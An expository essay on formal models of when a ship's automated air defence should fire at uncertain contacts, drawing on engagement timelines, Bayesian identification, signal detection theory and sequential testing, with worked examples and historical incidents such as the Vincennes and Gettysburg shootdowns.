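# Irreversible defensive decisions under uncertainty: formal models of automated engagement

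## What is being decided when a ship fires at an approaching contact?

The central decision in ship air defence is whether to fire at a contact, meaning any aircraft, missile or drone the ship has detected, whether or not it is dangerous. Crews usually have to decide before they know for certain what the contact is, so they may hold fire against a real threat or shoot at something harmless. In 1987, the American frigate USS Stark held its fire and two Iraqi missiles struck it. The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner the following year.

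Researchers have modelled this choice with tools from several fields. Decision theory weighs possible losses by their probabilities, sequential testing addresses when to stop collecting evidence, and the theory of real options puts a value on keeping a choice open. Other work covers how to allocate missiles among targets and how people perform when supervising machines. All of this work depends on the order of the steps in a ship's engagement, how long each step takes, and which steps nobody can reverse.

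### The engagement sequence

An engagement is the use of a weapon against a contact, from the order to fire to the result. It comes late in a longer sequence, which *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (Ousborne, 1993) divides into three jobs: detect, control and engage. A finer division has six steps: detect, track, identify, decide, fire and assess.

Detection begins with a radar echo, but waves, rain and coastlines also return echoes, so a single echo is weak evidence of a contact. Tracking joins a series of echoes into a path with a height, a speed and a heading, but even a tracked object may not exist. *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) describes a sea trial in which a layer of air near the surface trapped the radar beam, so that echoes from several hundred miles away appeared close by on the display.

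The most direct tool for identification is a transponder system called IFF, for "identification friend or foe". The ship transmits a coded query, and equipment aboard a friendly aircraft answers with the correct code. A correct answer is strong evidence that the contact is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because an attacking missile, an airliner without military codes and a friendly jet with a broken set all fail to answer a military query. The ship's own equipment can also fail. When the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet in December 2024, the sailors on watch did not know that their IFF system was not working, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Crews therefore also consider the contact's speed, course, radio replies and radar signals. Identification is harder close to land because,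 as Ousborne points out, operators there have to sort contacts in dense airline and merchant traffic into hostile, neutral and friendly.

Rules of engagement, the orders that tell a commander when to use force, determine whether a ship may fire at a contact, even one it has identified. American radio vocabulary separates a contact's identity from permission to fire. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025), the code list of a US military office for shared procedures, defines a "bogey" as a contact of unknown identity, a "bandit" as an identified enemy, with no permission to fire implied, and a "hostile" as an enemy on which the rules permit fire. Standing orders determine when a crew may fire at unknown contacts. Under "weapons free" a crew may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly; under "weapons tight", only at confirmed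 hostiles; under "weapons hold", only when attacked or on a formal order. The models need the hostile probability, p, which is the defender's current probability that the contact is attacking, whatever the rules allow.

A ship that acts against a contact can try to destroy it, which engineers call "hardkill", or make it miss, which they call "softkill". Hardkill uses interceptors, which are guided missiles, and close-in guns, which fill the last stretch of the contact's path with shells. Softkill uses jamming, which disturbs the attacker's radar, and decoys, which draw a missile towards a false target. Prengaman and colleagues describe a layered defence with decoys early, interceptors next and the gun last, since they thought it impractical to build one weapon that would stop a capable anti-ship missile with near certainty. The gun can also run out of ammunition quickly. The U.S. Navy's *MK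 15*, a fact file on the Phalanx close-in gun, gives a rate of 4,500 rounds a minute against missiles and a magazine of 1,550 rounds, which is enough for about 21 seconds of fire.

In the final step the crew or the computer assesses whether the shot worked, and fires again if it did not and time remains.

*Air Defense Engagement Sequence Evaluation* (Wallen, 1984) models a similar sequence for ground-based air defence as a finite state machine, a set of states with fixed rules for moving between them. The three states are search, engagement decision and engagement. Detecting an aircraft moves the unit from search to engagement decision. The unit returns to search if it judges the aircraft friendly, moves to engagement if it judges it hostile, and stays in the decision state to keep evaluating if the identity is unknown. Because these moves depend on perceived identity, a unit can follow every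 rule correctly and still destroy a friendly aircraft.

Wallen left the distance to the aircraft out of the model, reasoning that it does not change the order of the steps. That is a fair simplification for representing the sequence on a computer, but it removes the hardest part of the ship's problem, which is having to decide before a real missile arrives. In the model, an unknown contact can loop in the decision state for as long as it remains in view.

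### The time budget

The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile until it is close. The greatest distance in kilometres at which a ship's radar can pick it up is roughly

d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂),

where h₁ is the height of the antenna and h₂ the height of the target, both in metres. For an antenna 20 m above the water and a missile flying at 5 m, this gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km. A missile at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds. One at 900 m/s needs 31. A taller mast helps only slightly: at 30 m the horizon moves out by some 4 km, which is worth less than five seconds against the faster missile.

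Only part of this time is available for deciding. The firing window runs from the first to the last moment when a shot could protect the ship. It opens once the radar has a track good enough to shoot at. It closes before impact because the interceptor needs time to fly out and should meet the missile at some distance from the ship; Ousborne warns that debris from a very close intercept can still hit the ship. Suppose the two must meet at least r from the ship, the interceptor averages speed u, and the missile flies at speed v. The interceptor takes r/u to reach a meeting point at distance r, and the missile would take r/v to get from there to the ship, so the last useful launch comes r/u + r/v before impact.

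The table uses illustrative assumptions of 2 km for r, 900 m/s for u and five seconds for the time to build a track. Prengaman and colleagues give the 15 seconds in the last row as typical for a manual decision.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon to impact | 92 s | 31 s |
| Building a track | 5 s | 5 s |
| Last useful launch, before impact | 9 s | 4 s |
| Firing window | 78 s | 21 s |
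| Window left after a 15 s manual decision | 63 s | 6 s |

A crew has about a minute to decide against the slower missile. Against the faster one, a person can still approve a first shot but has little time left for a second. Prengaman and colleagues considered a harder case, with a horizon of about 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) and a missile covering half a nautical mile each second, which would hit 20 seconds after it was first seen. They concluded that a manual decision was not possible. Under the table's other assumptions, their case leaves a window of less than 11 seconds, too short for the 15-second decision. Whether a person can take part may thus depend on a few kilometres of detection range, and the horizon is only an upper limit on that range. A small missile against a cluttered coastal background may come closer before the radar detects it.

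A ship has far more time to respond to contacts at higher altitudes. By the same formula, an aircraft at 10,000 m comes over the ship's horizon about 430 km away and, at 250 m/s, takes nearly half an hour to arrive, though the radar may only be powerful enough to detect it at a much shorter range. The short warning time that justifies automatic fire is specific to fast, low missiles, and a crew facing an ordinary aircraft often has minutes to decide.

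### What cannot be undone

A crew can stop a gun but not the shells already in the air. Guided missiles allow slightly more control. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) distinguishes "fire and forget" weapons, which no one can recall after launch, from newer ones with a communications link that lets an operator redirect or abort them in flight. In the radio codes, "cease fire" leaves missiles in flight alone, while "hold fire" is an emergency order to stop shooting at a target and destroy the missiles already on their way to it.

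Such an abort happened in a June 2017 test. Military Times' *Sailor error led to failed US Navy ballistic missile intercept test* (2017), citing a source familiar with the test, reported that a sailor on the destroyer USS John Paul Jones mistakenly marked the target, a ballistic missile, as friendly, and the interceptor destroyed itself before reaching it. The abort mechanism worked, but it stopped a good shot because the identification was wrong, so an option to abort also adds a decision that someone can get wrong.

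Even when a missile can be aborted in flight, there is very little time to do it. An interceptor averaging 900 m/s covers 10 km in about 11 seconds, and within that time a person has to notice the mistake and get an order through to the missile. After the first report that the Gettysburg might be firing on its own side, the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Wallen's state machine lets a unit revise its assessment of an aircraft after firing, which is realistic, but this changes only what the unit does next. For most purposes, a model can treat the shot as final and add a small chance of abort if the weapon allows it.

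Holding fire can also lead to an irreversible outcome, since a hit on the ship cannot be undone. But a shot commits the defender at once, whereas a defender who waits can still fire a moment later, with better information. Once the firing window closes, waiting amounts to having chosen not to fire. Until then, each delay moves the intercept closer to the ship and leaves less time for a second attempt.

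Softkill measures partly avoid the dilemma, because launching a decoy at a harmless contact only wastes the decoy. Prengaman and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the whole sequence, so the more unintended damage an action could do, the less often the system may take it by mistake. Pointing a tracking radar at the wrong object therefore matters much less than launching a missile at it.

### Who gives the order

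Scharre and Horowitz sort weapons by how much control a person has over firing. A system with a human in the loop fires only after a person authorises the shot, while one with a human on the loop fires on its own unless a person stops it in time. They class weapons that nobody can monitor and halt as "out of the loop". In automatic mode, a defensive system selects and engages contacts that meet criteria set beforehand, so a supervised ship in this mode has a human on the loop. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing supervised defences of this kind for ships, bases and vehicles, and US policy on autonomous weapons provides for them separately.

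Aegis is the best-known example at sea. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* describes an automated command and weapons control system that works "from detection to kill" and whose radar can track more than 100 targets at once. In automatic mode, the system compares tracks with rules that people have set in advance. When a track satisfies them, it completes the engagement unless an operator halts it. Phalanx is a single gun mount with its own radar that searches for, evaluates, tracks and fires at targets, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. The U.S. Navy first installed it in 1980, on the carrier USS Coral Sea.

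Prengaman and colleagues printed a sample of such rules for the Ship Self-Defense System, which the Navy built for carriers and amphibious ships and which can control Phalanx along with other weapons. The rules are called "doctrine statements", and operators assign them to sectors around the ship. In the sample, Phalanx may fire automatically at an air contact that radar is tracking, that flies at 500 knots or more and whose identity is merely "unknown". The Rolling Airframe Missile, a short-range interceptor, has the same speed and identity conditions, but the contact must also have given one invalid response to an encrypted IFF query. The system may then launch two missiles without operator approval. Decoys, the least dangerous item on the list, are set to semi-automatic.

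The track must also score above a threshold before the weapon becomes available. The system estimates how often its sensors would produce a false track as convincing as this one, and the starting score is the base-10 logarithm of that interval in hours. If such a false track appears once in 24 hours, the score starts at 1.38. Each new detection raises the score and each miss lowers it. The thresholds are based on tolerated error rates. If a mistaken recommendation to a human operator is acceptable once in x hours, mistaken automatic gunfire is acceptable once in 10x hours and a mistaken automatic missile launch once in 100x hours. The value of x is classified. Officers who expect a heavy attack can select "sensitive" instead of "normal", which lets the weapon fire on a weaker track at a higher risk of error.

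The score is carefully engineered, but it measures whether an object is there, not whether it is attacking. A friendly jet returning to its carrier produces an excellent track, and in the sample only its speed and its identification would keep the gun from firing at it. Five hundred knots is not far above the cruising speed of an airliner.

Automatic mode therefore moves human judgement earlier. The officers who choose the speed, the identity condition and the sector are deciding about contacts they have not yet seen. Ousborne argued that operators should manage the system this way, through doctrine established beforehand, because there is too little time to react to each threat as it comes. Scharre and Horowitz accept that a person supervising the system "on the loop" may be unable to prevent the first wrong engagement, though that person can shut the system down before the next.

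### The problem to be modelled

A contact is either attacking or not, and the defender cannot observe which. Reports arrive one after another, and each raises or lowers the hostile probability p. At every moment in the firing window, the defender can fire or wait. Firing at a contact that is not attacking is a wrong engagement, with an expected loss W. Failing to stop one that is attacking is a missed attack, with a loss M. A missed attack can happen even if the defender fires, because a shot stops an attacker only with kill probability k. Once the window has closed, no shot can help. A solution is a rule that gives the choice with the smaller expected loss for each value of p and amount of time left.

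## How sure must the defender be before firing?

Suppose a crew has to choose now, with one shot available and no time for another report. Each of the four possible outcomes has an expected loss:

| | Contact is attacking | Contact is not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | (1 − k)M | W |
| Hold fire | M | 0 |

The loss from firing at an attacker is M times the chance that the shot fails. W covers every possible result of firing at a harmless contact, including a miss.

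A running example uses M = 100, W = 300 and k = 0.8. These values make a wrong engagement three times as bad as a missed attack, as it might be if the harmless contact were an airliner. In this example, 5% of contacts are attacking, and each identification report is right 90% of the time, for both attackers and harmless contacts. All these figures are invented for illustration.

### The static firing threshold

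Weighting each loss by its probability gives the expected loss of each action:

fire: p(1 − k)M + (1 − p)W

hold fire: pM

Firing is better when the first line is smaller than the second, which simplifies to pkM > (1 − p)W. The left side is the loss a shot can expect to prevent, and the right side is the loss it can expect to cause. Solving for p gives the static firing threshold:

p > W / (W + kM)

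In the running example, this threshold is 300/380, or 0.79. At p = 0.6, the contact is more likely than not to be attacking, but the crew should still hold fire because the expected loss is 60 from holding and 132 from firing.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of W to kM, so a commander need not put an absolute value on either error. If W were 30 instead of 300, the threshold would fall to 0.27. A lower kill probability raises the threshold, because the shot offers less protection for the same risk. With k = 0.5, the crew needs a p of 0.86. This holds only if the weapon misses attackers in particular more often, because they are fast or manoeuvre. A weapon that misses everything more often also hits harmless contacts less often, so W falls along with k and the threshold may not change.

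The formula assumes that an attacker always hits if nobody engages it. In practice, some missiles malfunction and decoys draw others away. If an unengaged attacker hits half the time, firing at it prevents half as much loss on average, and the threshold rises to 0.88. The formula also leaves out the ammunition used and every other contact.

Setting W and M is mostly a matter of judgement. Dean and Handley (2006), in *Representing the Human Decision Maker in Combat Identification*, sketch the trade-off as two curves. As rules of engagement tighten, friendly fire causes fewer casualties and enemy fire causes more, so total casualties are lowest at some intermediate level of strictness. Minimising that total treats every casualty as equal, which commanders may not want. In the 1991 Gulf War, two American A-10 aircraft destroyed two British armoured vehicles and killed nine soldiers. Dean and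 Handley, of the British defence laboratory Dstl, judged that the incident had no effect on the war's outcome but huge political significance. It strained the coalition and, according to serving officers, slowed British units overnight. W has to include effects like these as well as the deaths.

### From reports to a probability

To use the threshold, the crew needs a value for p. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, is simplest in terms of odds, meaning p/(1 − p):

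odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this report from an attacking contact divided by the probability of getting it from a harmless one. For a "hostile" report in the running example, it is 0.9/0.1, or 9.

The starting probability, or prior, of 0.05 means odds of 1 to 19. One "hostile" report makes them 9 to 19, so p rises to 9/28, or 0.32. Firing at that point has an expected loss of 210, against 32 for holding fire. A second independent report makes the odds 81 to 19 and p = 0.81, just above the threshold. Firing now has a slightly smaller expected loss than holding fire, 73 against 81.

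The same calculation can be done with counts of contacts. Suppose that, of 2,000 contacts, 100 are attacking and 1,900 are harmless. A first report labels 90 of the attackers and 190 of the harmless contacts "hostile", so about two-thirds of the contacts with that label are harmless. A second report repeats the label for 81 of the 90 attackers and 19 of the 190 harmless contacts. A crew that fires only after two such reports engages those 81 attackers and 19 harmless contacts. Its total expected loss over the 2,000 contacts is 9,220, compared with 10,000 for never firing. Firing after a single report would raise the total to 59,800, about six times the loss from never firing.

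People easily mistake "right 90% of the time" for a 90% chance that a contact reported hostile is hostile. The two figures are equal here only when half of all contacts are attacking. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect, where the base rate is the share of contacts that are attacking. The next table shows how the chance that a contact reported hostile is hostile changes with the base rate.

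| Prior | p after one "hostile" report | p after two | Reports needed to pass 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 2 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |

The right prior probability that an unknown aircraft is hostile depends on the ship's location and recent events. Ralston's *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (1999) suggests that after several days of a successful air campaign, 99% of unknown aircraft might be friendly. A crew that still assumed that half were hostile would fire on far too little evidence. Dean and Handley list the pilot's expectation of seeing enemy vehicles as one possible cause of the 1991 attack.

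Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the reports err independently. If one fault can produce both reports, the second raises the odds by less than a factor of nine and may not raise them at all.

### Sensitivity and the decision criterion

Most sensors measure quantities that vary by degree, such as speed or the shape of a radar echo. A person or a program turns the measurement into "hostile" or "harmless" by setting a threshold. Signal detection theory separates the quality of the measurement from the position of the threshold. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) traces the theory to nineteenth-century work on why people misjudge weights, which psychologists extended to yes-or-no judgements in the 1950s.

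Each contact gets a score for how threatening it looks. Attackers score higher on average, but some harmless contacts score higher than some attackers, so the two distributions overlap. The crew picks a score, called the criterion, and fires at any contact above it. An attacker above the criterion is a hit, and one below it is a miss. A harmless contact above the criterion is a false alarm, and one below it is a correct rejection. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, measured in standard deviations.

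The percentage of correct answers mixes up how well someone can tell old from new with how ready they are to answer "old". Wixted compares two people in a memory test with 25 faces they have seen before and 25 new ones. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones, so 84% of their answers are correct. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but wrongly claims to recognise 50% of the new ones, so 74% are correct. Both have a d′ of about 2, which means their memories are equally good, but the second person is readier to answer "old".

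Suppose the threat scores in the running example follow two bell curves of equal width, one for each group of contacts. If reports are right 90% of the time for both groups, d′ is 2.56 and the criterion lies midway between the two averages. The table applies different criteria to a single reading of each of the 2,000 contacts. Each criterion is given in standard deviations above the average score of the harmless contacts. The last row assumes a hypothetical better sensor.

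| d′ | Criterion | Attackers engaged, of 100 | Harmless contacts engaged, of 1,900 | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Never fire | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 2.56 | 1.28 | 90 | 190 | 59,800 |
| 2.56 | 2.00 | 71 | 43 | 17,300 |
| 2.56 | 2.95 | 35 | 3 | 8,100 |
| 3.50 | 2.97 | 70 | 3 | 5,200 |

The best criterion for the original sensor is 2.95. This follows from a standard result, restated in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025), that the rule with the lowest average loss compares the likelihood ratio of the evidence with a fixed number. Here that number is about 71, the prior odds against an attack (19) multiplied by W/(kM) (3.75). This is the static firing threshold in another form, which is why one "hostile" report, with a ratio of 9, is not enough to fire, but two, with a combined ratio of 81, are.

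Plotting hits against false alarms for every possible criterion gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic. A stricter criterion moves the crew along the curve, to fewer false alarms but also fewer hits. A better sensor raises the whole curve. In the table, the better sensor doubles the number of attackers engaged, from 35 to 70, with the same three wrong engagements, which no change of criterion could achieve with the original sensor.

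Requiring a second "hostile" report makes the rule stricter and also adds new evidence. Under the two-report rule, the defender engages 81 attackers, with false alarms on 1% of harmless contacts. With a single reading and a criterion strict enough to reach the same 1%, the defender would engage only 59 attackers.

Some designers prefer to limit errors rather than assign a loss to a wrong engagement. *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic* (Rosario, 2007) does this for a munition that searches an area for one target among many false ones. The method maximises the chance of attacking the real target while capping the chance of attacking a false one. Similarly, the US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System has tolerated error rates that limit how often a weapon may fire on a false track. A cap still implies a value for the loss from a wrong engagement. With the running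 example's sensor and prior, a limit of one false alarm per 100 harmless contacts would minimise expected loss only if W were about 61, so this seemingly cautious limit implies that a wrong engagement is less serious than a missed attack.

Experiments on people can measure sensitivity and criterion separately. Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, had 79 US soldiers tell enemies from friends in virtual reality by their camouflage. Some figures wore a blend of the two patterns, which made them hard to classify, and in one session a belt gave the soldiers an electric shock for each error. Performance varied with the clarity of the pattern. The threat of shock changed decision times and confidence but neither sensitivity nor criterion. Earlier experiments that the team cites had found that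 such threats made people readier to shoot, with more hits and more false alarms. The team cautions that laboratories struggle to reproduce the stress of real operations, so the result is weak evidence about a crew under attack.

### How identification systems represent evidence

Ralston, who worked at the US Institute for Defense Analyses, describes each source of evidence with a table that lists the probability of each possible output when the aircraft is friendly and when it is hostile. In his invented figures, a friendly aircraft answers an IFF query 60% of the time and a hostile one appears to answer 10% of the time. An answer therefore divides the odds of hostility by six, while silence multiplies them by only 2.25.

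Three more sources, each with three possible outputs, bring the number of combinations to 54. A rule specifies whether to declare the aircraft hostile for each combination, so about 10¹⁶ rules are possible. Ralston cuts these to 55 by ranking the combinations by likelihood ratio and declaring the aircraft hostile for every combination above some cut-off. No other rule correctly identifies more hostile aircraft at the same rate of declaring friendly ones hostile. The ranking depends only on the sensors, and the cut-off depends only on the priors and how serious each kind of error is, so commanders can change the cut-off without changing the ranking.

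With 90% of aircraft friendly and a heavy penalty for declaring a friend hostile, Ralston's cut-off is a likelihood ratio of 81 (it matches the two-report ratio in the running example only by coincidence). The system then declares only 13% of hostile aircraft "hostile" and places another 65% in a category called "unknown-assume enemy", which would not necessarily lead to immediate engagement. With 99% friendly, the cut-off rises to 891, but even the combination of outputs that points most strongly to a hostile aircraft reaches only 270, so the best policy under these penalties is never to declare anything hostile. Adding three mediocre but independent sources reduces errors against friends from about 1% to 0.2% at the setting that catches half of the hostile aircraft.

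NATO developed a similar standard process. *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities* (Stroscher and Schneider) describes a draft version, and *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (Bodenmüller) describes a later one for naval and ground-based systems. The computer converts each source's output into a "likelihood vector", a list of how probable that output would be for each type of object. It multiplies the vectors and applies a prior, the "force mix ratio", which describes what operators expect to find in the area. It then combines the resulting probabilities with a table of losses and recommends the identity with the lowest expected loss.

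Those losses are for attaching the wrong label, so a "hostile" recommendation is not yet a decision to fire. Operators can switch to a different loss table when the alert state changes from peace to tension, or when a contact enters a self-defence zone. The recommended label may then change even though the evidence and p have not, so an officer who reads "hostile" as a measure of probability could be badly misled.

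Bodenmüller recommends that ships exchange likelihood vectors instead of final identities, because the receiver cannot judge the evidence behind a bare label. A yes-or-no report also discards the strength of the evidence, which is why two such reports produced a total loss of 9,220 in the running example, while one graded reading with the best criterion produced 8,100. Multiplication can also hide information, because a "hostile" and a "harmless" report cancel exactly and return p to 0.05, as though no sensor had reported. The NATO process therefore checks for contradictions between sources and alerts the operator.

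Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, argues that Bayesian methods have a deeper problem, because they divide all the probability among the listed explanations even when none of them fits. In his example, a patient sees two doctors. One thinks migraine is 99% likely and a stroke 1%, while the other thinks allergies are 99% likely and a stroke 1%. Each gives the other's preferred diagnosis zero probability, so combining their opinions by Bayes' rule gives a stroke a probability of 100%. Farrell's alternative, the transferable belief model, can assign belief to "none of the above", which receives 99.99% in this example.

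The example depends on each doctor giving the other's diagnosis a probability of exactly zero. If each had given it 1%, the Bayesian probability of a stroke would be about half a percent. Farrell's model also has to turn beliefs into probabilities before anyone can act on them, and his formula for this removes the "none of the above" share, which makes a stroke certain again in the doctors' case. The model's contribution is a warning that the list of explanations may be incomplete, which is useful to a crew if someone heeds it before firing.

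A system can also attach evidence to the wrong contact. Farrell considers an enemy and a civilian aircraft whose paths cross, after which the system cannot tell which is which. A sound system gives both tracks the same uncertain identity until new evidence separates them. If it later identifies one as civilian, it can infer that the other is the enemy. A system that did not account for this ambiguity could label the civilian aircraft hostile with high confidence, and no choice of threshold would protect the aircraft.

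The models so far treat the decision-maker as a calculator. Dean and Handley's simulation, INCIDER, gives that person expectations, a degree of trust in each sensor and a tendency to cling to a first impression. The stronger that tendency, the more evidence it takes to change the person's mind. The simulated observer can pause or move closer for a better look, and commits to an identification only on reaching a set level of certainty, time or stress. When Dean and Handley described the model, it covered only a stationary object on land, and nobody had yet validated it against real behaviour.

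## When is it better to wait for more evidence?

The static firing threshold comes from comparing firing now with never firing. While the firing window is open, the crew can also wait for another report and then choose. That report may show that the contact is harmless, but the delay may make the shot less effective.

### Wald's sequential test

The mathematics of when to stop collecting evidence grew out of naval gunnery. During the Second World War, the US Navy compared shell designs by firing a set number of rounds. One of its captains objected that an experienced officer could see which shell was better long before the trial ended. The statistician Abraham Wald learned of the problem and devised the sequential probability ratio test in 1943.

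After each report, the tester multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the reports so far. The tester declares the contact hostile if the product reaches an upper boundary, declares it harmless if the product falls to a lower boundary, and otherwise takes another report. The boundaries depend on two tolerated error rates: α, the chance of declaring a harmless contact hostile, and β, the chance of declaring an attacker harmless.

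upper boundary = (1 − β)/α

lower boundary = β/(1 − α)

In the running example, each "hostile" report multiplies the product by 9 and each "harmless" report divides it by 9. With boundaries at 81 and 1/81, the test ends as soon as one kind of report leads the other by two. It misclassifies about 1.2% of attackers and 1.2% of harmless contacts, and it needs 2.4 reports on average. A crew that always took the same number of reports and went with the majority would need five to be at least as accurate. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

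*Boost-Phase Identification of Theater Ballistic Missiles Using Radar Measurements* (Almogi-Nadler, Oshman and Ben-Asher, 2004) applied the test to missile defence. A radar on an unmanned aircraft tracks a climbing ballistic missile, and the test has about 30 seconds to identify which of two types it is. Types such as the Scud-B and Scud-C follow almost the same path while their engines burn, so each measurement provides little information and the test has to combine many of them. In simulations, it reached acceptable error rates in a reasonable time even when the launch place and time were unknown. But both types are attacking missiles, so the test identifies the target without deciding whether to shoot.

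Wald's test has no time limit. In the running example, 18% of contacts need more than two reports and 3% need more than four, and a ship may not have time for them. The test's boundaries also come from chosen error rates and don't account for W, M or a falling kill probability. Kenneth Arrow, David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick solved a version based on expected losses in 1949, as *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) notes. With unlimited time and a fixed loss per observation, its boundaries are also constant, because a tester who reaches the same probability later faces the same problem as before. A crew with a missile approaching has less time left after each report, so its problem changes even at the same probability.

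### Solving backwards from the last shot

Suppose the firing window contains n opportunities to fire, with a new report arriving between each one and the next. The kill probability at opportunity i is kᵢ. Let Vᵢ(p) be the lowest expected loss the crew can achieve from that point on, if the hostile probability is p. The crew compares two losses:

fire now: Fᵢ(p) = p(1 − kᵢ)M + (1 − p)W

wait: Cᵢ(p) = h Vᵢ₊₁(p⁺) + (1 − h) Vᵢ₊₁(p⁻)

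and takes the smaller:

Vᵢ(p) = min{Fᵢ(p), Cᵢ(p)}

Here h is the chance that the next report will be "hostile", p⁺ is the probability of hostility after such a report, and p⁻ is the probability of hostility after a "harmless" one. All three follow from Bayes' rule. After the last opportunity, no shot can help, so Vₙ₊₁(p) = pM.

The loss from waiting depends on what the crew would do next, so the calculation starts at the last opportunity to fire and works backward. At that point, waiting means never firing, so the choice is the static one. Solving it gives Vₙ for every p, and Vₙ gives the loss from waiting one step earlier, and so on back to the present. Mathematicians call this method dynamic programming and problems of this kind optimal stopping problems.

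In the running example, two "hostile" reports bring p to 0.81. Firing now then has an expected loss of 73.2, slightly lower than the 81 for never firing. Suppose the crew can also wait for one more report, but waiting lowers the kill probability from 0.8 to 0.75.

There is a 75% chance that the third report is also "hostile", which would raise p to 0.97, and the crew would fire. Otherwise p falls to 0.32 and the crew holds fire. Weighted by probability, the two outcomes add 23.9 and 8.1 to the expected loss, for a total of 32.0. The value of waiting is therefore 41.2, the amount by which it lowers the expected loss compared with firing now.

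Firing as soon as the static threshold is met is far too early in this example, and nearly all of the benefit of waiting comes from harmless contacts. The expected loss from wrong engagements falls from 57 to 5.7, because nine in ten harmless contacts are reported as harmless and not engaged. The expected loss from missed attacks rises from 16.2 to 26.3, partly because the later shot is less likely to kill and partly because a real attacker is sometimes reported as harmless. Waiting remains better until the later shot's kill probability falls to about 0.19.

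This assumes that an attacker cannot hit the ship before the next opportunity. If it can, the effective kill probability is lower. A one-in-three chance of being hit first would cut it from 0.75 to 0.5 and raise the loss from waiting to 50.3, still well below the 73.2 from firing at once. Firing at once would be better only if the chance of being hit first exceeded about 75%.

A third report is worth waiting for only if one of its possible results would change what the crew does. If W were 30 instead of 300, the crew would fire whatever the third report turned out to be, so waiting would only weaken the shot and raise the expected loss from 21.9 to 26.0. Waiting is also a mistake with W = 300 if the third report merely repeats a fault that produced the other two. It then carries no information, and waiting raises the expected loss from 73.2 to 77.3.

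### How the waiting region closes

The next table extends the example to four opportunities to fire, with the kill probability falling by 0.05 from each to the next. The crew should wait if the probability that the target is hostile lies between the two values in the middle columns. Below the lower value, it would hold fire even if every remaining report were "hostile".

| Reports still to come | Kill probability now | No later report can justify firing below | Fire now above | Static threshold |
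|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.006 | 0.975 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The waiting region covers almost every probability at first and vanishes at the last opportunity. A crew that starts at p = 0.05 and follows the table fires only after three "hostile" reports in a row. Of 2,000 contacts, it engages 73 of the 100 attackers and 2 of the 1,900 harmless contacts. Although waiting for the third report lowers the kill probability, the crew's total expected loss is about 5,830, against 9,220 for a crew that fires after two reports with a kill probability of 0.8.

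Most of the benefit of waiting comes from the first extra report. At p = 0.81, the expected loss is 32.0 if the crew can wait for one more report and 28.1 if it can wait for up to three. The number of reports it can wait for depends on the missile's speed. If each independent report took ten seconds, the crew would have time for seven more in the 78-second firing window calculated earlier for a missile at 300 m/s, and for two more in the 21-second window at 900 m/s.

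Frazier and Yu (2007), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, proved that the range of beliefs for which it is better to wait shrinks over time in a general model of decisions with a deadline. In the model, a person watches a stream of noisy evidence and has to say which of two sources produced it. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, c for each unit of delay, and d for running out of time. The deadline may be uncertain, as long as its probability distribution is known.

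The proof compares the expected loss from stopping now with the expected loss from continuing, both plotted against p. The stopping curve is shaped like a tent, lowest at 0 and 1, where the person is certain, and highest in the middle. The continuing curve is concave, meaning it never bends upwards, and it lies above the tent at both ends because someone who is already certain gains nothing from more evidence. The curves therefore cross twice or not at all, so if continuing is ever better, it is better over a single interval of p. One step later the deadline is nearer, and the loss from continuing has risen by at least c, while the loss from stopping has risen by exactly c. The interval therefore stays the same or shrinks. At the last moment, a person who continues is certain to fail to answer, so the interval is empty.

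*Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) studies how many answers to buy from online workers. It reaches a similar result for tests with a maximum length, whose boundaries move closer together until they meet at the last observation.

Frazier and Yu's theorem requires d, the penalty for running out of time, to be at least one half, which is the expected penalty for a blind guess. If d were smaller, people might prefer to let time run out, and the waiting region could widen as the deadline approached. A ship's crew is partly in this position, because letting the firing window close is the same as deciding not to fire, which is often right. The theorem therefore does not apply unchanged to a ship, but there is still no reason to wait for more evidence past the last opportunity to fire, because no later report can affect the decision.

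The model in *Grab It Before It's Gone* (Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues, 2025) is a closer match. An observer uses a noisy signal to learn whether a reward is good or bad, but the reward may disappear before the observer takes it. One of the paper's examples is a company interviewing an applicant who may accept another offer. In the ship's version, the reward for firing is kM if the contact is attacking and −W if it is not, and the falling kill probability corresponds to the risk that the reward disappears. The paper shows that rejecting the reward early never helps, because the observer can always reject it at the end. The same is true for a crew with nothing else to do, but a crew with several contacts to watch may have good reason to dismiss one early.

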